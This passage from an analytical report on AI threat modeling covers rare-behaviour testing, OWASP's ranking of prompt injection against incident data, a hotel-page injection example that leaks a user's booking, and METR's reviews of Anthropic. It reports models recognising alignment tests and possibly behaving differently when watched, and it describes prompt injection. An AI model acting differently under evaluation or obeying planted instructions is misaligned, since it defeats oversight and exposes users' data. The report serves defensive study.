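Tests can also record zero cases of a behaviour because it is rare. If a model does something once in 300 runs, as Mythos 5.1 did, a test of 100 runs has only about a 28% chance of catching it. If the runs are independent, zero cases in 300 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would be a great many conversations for a popular assistant.

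A worse problem is that models may recognise a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic's later models attacked much less but mentioned this possibility far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models are better behaved or better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. AISI gives a similar warning about its sabotage tests, which also cover a limited number of scenarios.

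Open-ended testing and lists make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. A tester with no list can notice that something feels off but may be unable to name the problem or say how often it happens. A list doesn't help testers notice a problem that isn't on it, but once someone has named and added the problem, the list reminds later teams to test for it. Before each model change, the company in the assistant example could set aside some testing time for people to use the product for their own mail and travel, without a list. They would write down anything that bothered them, and someone with the power to delay the release would have to answer each note in writing. Nobody has measured how much this would catch. At OpenAI in April 2025, it would at least have required a written answer to the testers who said the model felt slightly off.

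## How threat models compare with recorded incidents, and who checks them

Written answers like these would also let a company check, after something goes wrong, whether anyone had raised the problem. Answering Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", requires comparing the threats people identified with the incidents that occurred, and none of the experiments on STRIDE or threat catalogues did this. OWASP made such a comparison for the 2026 edition of its top ten, and the threat its experts ranked first differed from the one ranked first in the incident data.

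### OWASP's vote and the incident record

OWASP collected 7,714 incidents involving language models. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) lists four public sources for them. Three (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) catalogue software flaws, while AIAAIC collects reports of harm and controversy involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP built classifiers to read the incidents and found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. That left out 1,075, or about 14%.

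The project then combined the incidents with a vote among practitioners. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking because the project's leaders did not want one unusual year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in recorded incidents, so it would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had counted incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom in the vote. Sensitive information disclosure had the same rank in both, and excessive agency had a similar rank.

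Roughly 29 practitioners voted in the survey, according to RockCyber, though OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition. RockCyber's figure is probably right, because the firm belongs to Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as one of the project's two leads. With 29 voters, three people changing their minds would shift about a tenth of the vote.

RockCyber also reports how well the vote and the record agreed, using a measure called Cohen's kappa. It takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

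Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.20 for OWASP's vote and record. Two people would get the same kappa if they each divided ten threats into a more serious five and a less serious five and agreed on six of the ten. They would agree on about five by chance, so kappa would be (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.20. The 90% confidence interval for OWASP's kappa runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance. Collecting more incidents probably wouldn't narrow the interval much, because there are so few categories to compare.

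### What the weights do

A simple way to combine two rankings is to average the ranks, giving the vote three times the weight of the other ranking. In the table below, only the ranks for prompt injection are real, and the rest are invented. A lower score means a higher place on the list.

| Threat | Rank in vote | Rank in incidents | Score with 75% for the vote | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
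| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7.00 | 5.0 |

For prompt injection, the first score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. OWASP's choice to give incidents 25% of the weight is reasonable for a first attempt with messy data, but misinformation would rank above prompt injection if incidents counted for more than 8/19, or about 42%.

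In this example, averaging the ranks puts prompt injection third, but the published list puts it first. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks. If prompt injection scored 95 out of 100 in the vote and 5 in the incidents, it would get 72.5, just ahead of a threat that scored 70 in both. Invicti suggests instead that prompt injection stayed first mainly because the project thought good defences had kept its incident count low. In that case, judgement affected the ranking twice, once through the vote and again in how the project interpreted the data. This conflicts with ReversingLabs's account, in which every final rank is determined by giving the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

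OWASP's older list for web applications gives more weight to data. According to Primeau (2026), writing for the security company Patrowl, OWASP first orders the categories by data, then reserves two of the ten places for threats that a community survey highlights. It reserves them because years can pass before the industry can test for a new kind of flaw at scale. Under that rule, prompt injection would probably still have made the AI list, and readers would have known that it was included on expert judgement.

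### Why so few prompt injections are on record

OWASP explains this as a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean attacks reach a public database. This could well be true. If the example assistant refuses to email any address the user did not supply, the hotel page may fool the model but have no effect, and nobody will report it.

If prompt injection causes few recorded incidents because defences work, as OWASP argues, the same should be true of sensitive information disclosure. Companies have fought leaks for decades and practitioners rank the threat near the top, yet it also ranks high in the incident record. OWASP's explanation also seems to conflict with what the list's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs. He said that people now regard prompt injection as unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect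 them. Both can be true if the defences that work are those that limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because a low number of incidents would count as evidence that defences work and a high number as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous. A company could test it by counting how many injection attempts its own filters and permission checks stop.

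RockCyber argues, more convincingly, that the databases collect a different kind of problem. A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection usually has no version number or patch, and often no vendor agrees that it is a flaw.

Misinformation has no version number either, so its high rank probably comes mostly from AIAAIC. That would make the ranking depend on how many incidents each source supplied. Here is an invented example:

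| Source | Incidents | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-flaw databases | 5,000 | 200 | 100 |
| AI-harm database | 1,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 6,000 | 210 | 500 |

In total, misinformation has more than twice as many entries as prompt injection, but in the software-flaw databases prompt injection has twice as many as misinformation. The ranking depends on which records are counted, while the actual frequency of each threat stays the same.

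Victims also have to notice that something happened. Someone who looks up a quotation and finds that the assistant made it up knows that the assistant failed. The user who asked about hotels in Lisbon gets a good comparison and may never learn that a stranger has their booking confirmation. RockCyber points out that most monitoring looks for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output, and a model that follows a planted instruction produces none of these.

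Many organisations rely on monitoring of that kind. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. They less often used controls built in-house or features built into AI and cloud services, and they used products made specifically for AI security least often.

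Finally, classifying incidents by outcome would put the hotel attack under disclosure of sensitive information rather than prompt injection, so some of the gap between those two entries may be due to how incidents are classified.

Sorting incidents into a list also makes the list look more complete than it is, because a new kind of failure tends to end up under the nearest heading. OWASP's classifiers had at least twelve categories, since prompt injection came twelfth, so the data could have put a category from outside the published ten on the list, but not one that nobody had written down. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, assigns every entry to categories on OWASP's lists and to other frameworks, so anyone who used those labels to test OWASP's coverage would find that every entry fits. A fairer test would have people describe each incident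 in their own words first, then count how many match no heading.

The low count is therefore poor evidence that prompt injection is rare. The high count for misinformation is harder to dismiss, although journalists' interest in chatbot blunders may have inflated it. According to Invicti, practitioners may underestimate misinformation because many still imagine a person reading a wrong answer, when the answer may now trigger an action. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a serious security flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The company behind the report's example assistant should probably worry more about the wrong dose than OWASP's voters would have.

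RockCyber advises companies to spend first where the practitioner vote and the incident record agree, then adjust for their own exposure. The advice to adjust for exposure is better than the advice to start where the rankings agree. Practitioners read about incidents before they vote, and the same project defined the categories for both rankings, so the rankings are less independent than RockCyber implies by comparing them to two witnesses.

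### Threat models that nobody reopens

A company's own incidents are a better test of its threat model than OWASP's incidents, but interviews with 13 people at Dutch organizations suggest that companies seldom make the comparison. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) presents these interviews in a report for the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which commissioned the work. Verreydt and colleagues later published a conference paper on the same interviews, so the two count as one study.

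Almost everyone interviewed thought that teams should revisit their threat models regularly, but most teams made one and rarely updated it. Security staff were busy with a backlog of high-risk systems already running, which left little time for new designs. None of the organisations had a tool that prompted a new analysis when the software changed.

Follow-up was also inconsistent and usually depended on the development team and the product owner, who decides what the team works on next. One interviewee said the product owner didn't find the results "exciting enough right now". Penetration testers often found problems that a team had identified earlier and never fixed.

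The interviewees had no good way to measure whether threat modeling worked. One called it "an article of faith" and described colleagues as part of "the threat modeling church". Most valued the discussion more than the document because the discussion taught developers to think about security. Interviewees did report some successes, including a ransomware attack prevented by a threat model that an organisation had made while buying software. One person suggested checking whether penetration tests find problems the threat model missed. Two wanted incident responders to attend the sessions because they know what attackers actually do, but responders rarely had time.

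The interviews may give too favourable a picture of threat modeling because the centre supplied the contacts, most interviewees were advocates of the practice, and none came from an organisation that had tried it and given up. They also ended in February 2023, before most companies had an AI assistant. Outdated threat models are a bigger problem for an assistant because each new underlying language model can change its behaviour.

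### Scoring a threat model against a company's own incidents

Good work can lower the obvious score for a threat model, which is the share of incidents it had listed. Suppose two teams each face 40 real threats, and each threat a team does not fix leads to one incident.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Threats fixed | 25 | 0 |
| Incidents | 15 | 40 |
| Incidents the team had listed | 5 | 20 |
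| Share of incidents listed | 33% | 50% |

Team A found more threats and had far fewer incidents, but Team B gets the better score because the threats Team A found and fixed never became incidents. Most of Team A's remaining incidents therefore came from threats it missed. This is a real defence effect, and unlike OWASP's, it can be checked, because Team A can show what it fixed.

To correct for this, a team can also count attacks that its controls stopped and faults that testers found before release. If each of Team A's 25 fixes stopped one recorded event, the team had listed 30 of 40 events, or 75%. For each event that caused harm, the team can then check whether a category, a specific threat, a test or a fix was missing. This is more useful than the percentage because each gap needs a different remedy.

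The team also has to check that its fixes still work. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it retroactively changed its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. The company had identified the threat and believed its defence worked, so listing more threats would not have helped.

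### What the law requires

Some developers now have to show outsiders part of this work. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, developers who sign must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other large-scale risks, using information that includes past incidents.

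American states put more emphasis on publication and reporting. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes an Illinois law that is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

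These duties should eventually produce better records, especially of incidents that a company would rather not mention, but they will not cover much of the harm this kind of product can do to its users. The state laws are aimed at companies that develop the most advanced models, so a firm that rents a model for its assistant would normally fall outside them. A double dose, an accepted rent rise or a forged tax letter would probably not count as a critical safety incident either.

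Another European reporting duty, under the Cyber Resilience Act, began on 11 September 2026 and covers exploited flaws and severe security incidents in digital products. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, says the duty is not aimed at the harm an agent can do with permissions it was given. Reports of exploited flaws will also add to the kind of record that already undercounts prompt injection.

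The Dutch interviewees thought that forcing teams to do threat modeling turns it into box-ticking, and one feared that people under compliance requirements would "just not write stuff down anymore". A legal duty to publish could have the same effect on a company, because a candid list of unsolved threats, though useful to engineers, would be embarrassing in public. Letting an auditor see the internal version would reduce that problem, provided the company has written one.

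### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outside checks can achieve and how much they depend on access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed.

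Two more reviews followed in the autumn, on different sections of the August report and with very different access.

| | Misalignment, October 2026 | Automated research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
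| METR's view of the risk | Low, though the report's argument was inadequate | Low, though models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and during its publication review they changed some wording and details but none of their conclusions. They were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

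The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much more information. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Comparing only the overall risk ratings would have missed this disagreement about the threshold.

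More access also made METR's work harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

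This is still a much stronger check than a company can perform on itself. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. Claude may well catch errors, but its review isn't independent. Preparing material for an outside reader can also help a company find problems, as when Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity test incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

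METR (2026) argues in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. That makes sense, since some of the worst behaviour appears while staff use a model internally. Periodic assessments would also suit the example assistant, although its threats are smaller and a group like METR is unlikely to review them. Every three months, the company could give the threat model, the complaints and the list of blocked actions to somebody who did not build the product, and ask which complaints the team should have seen coming.
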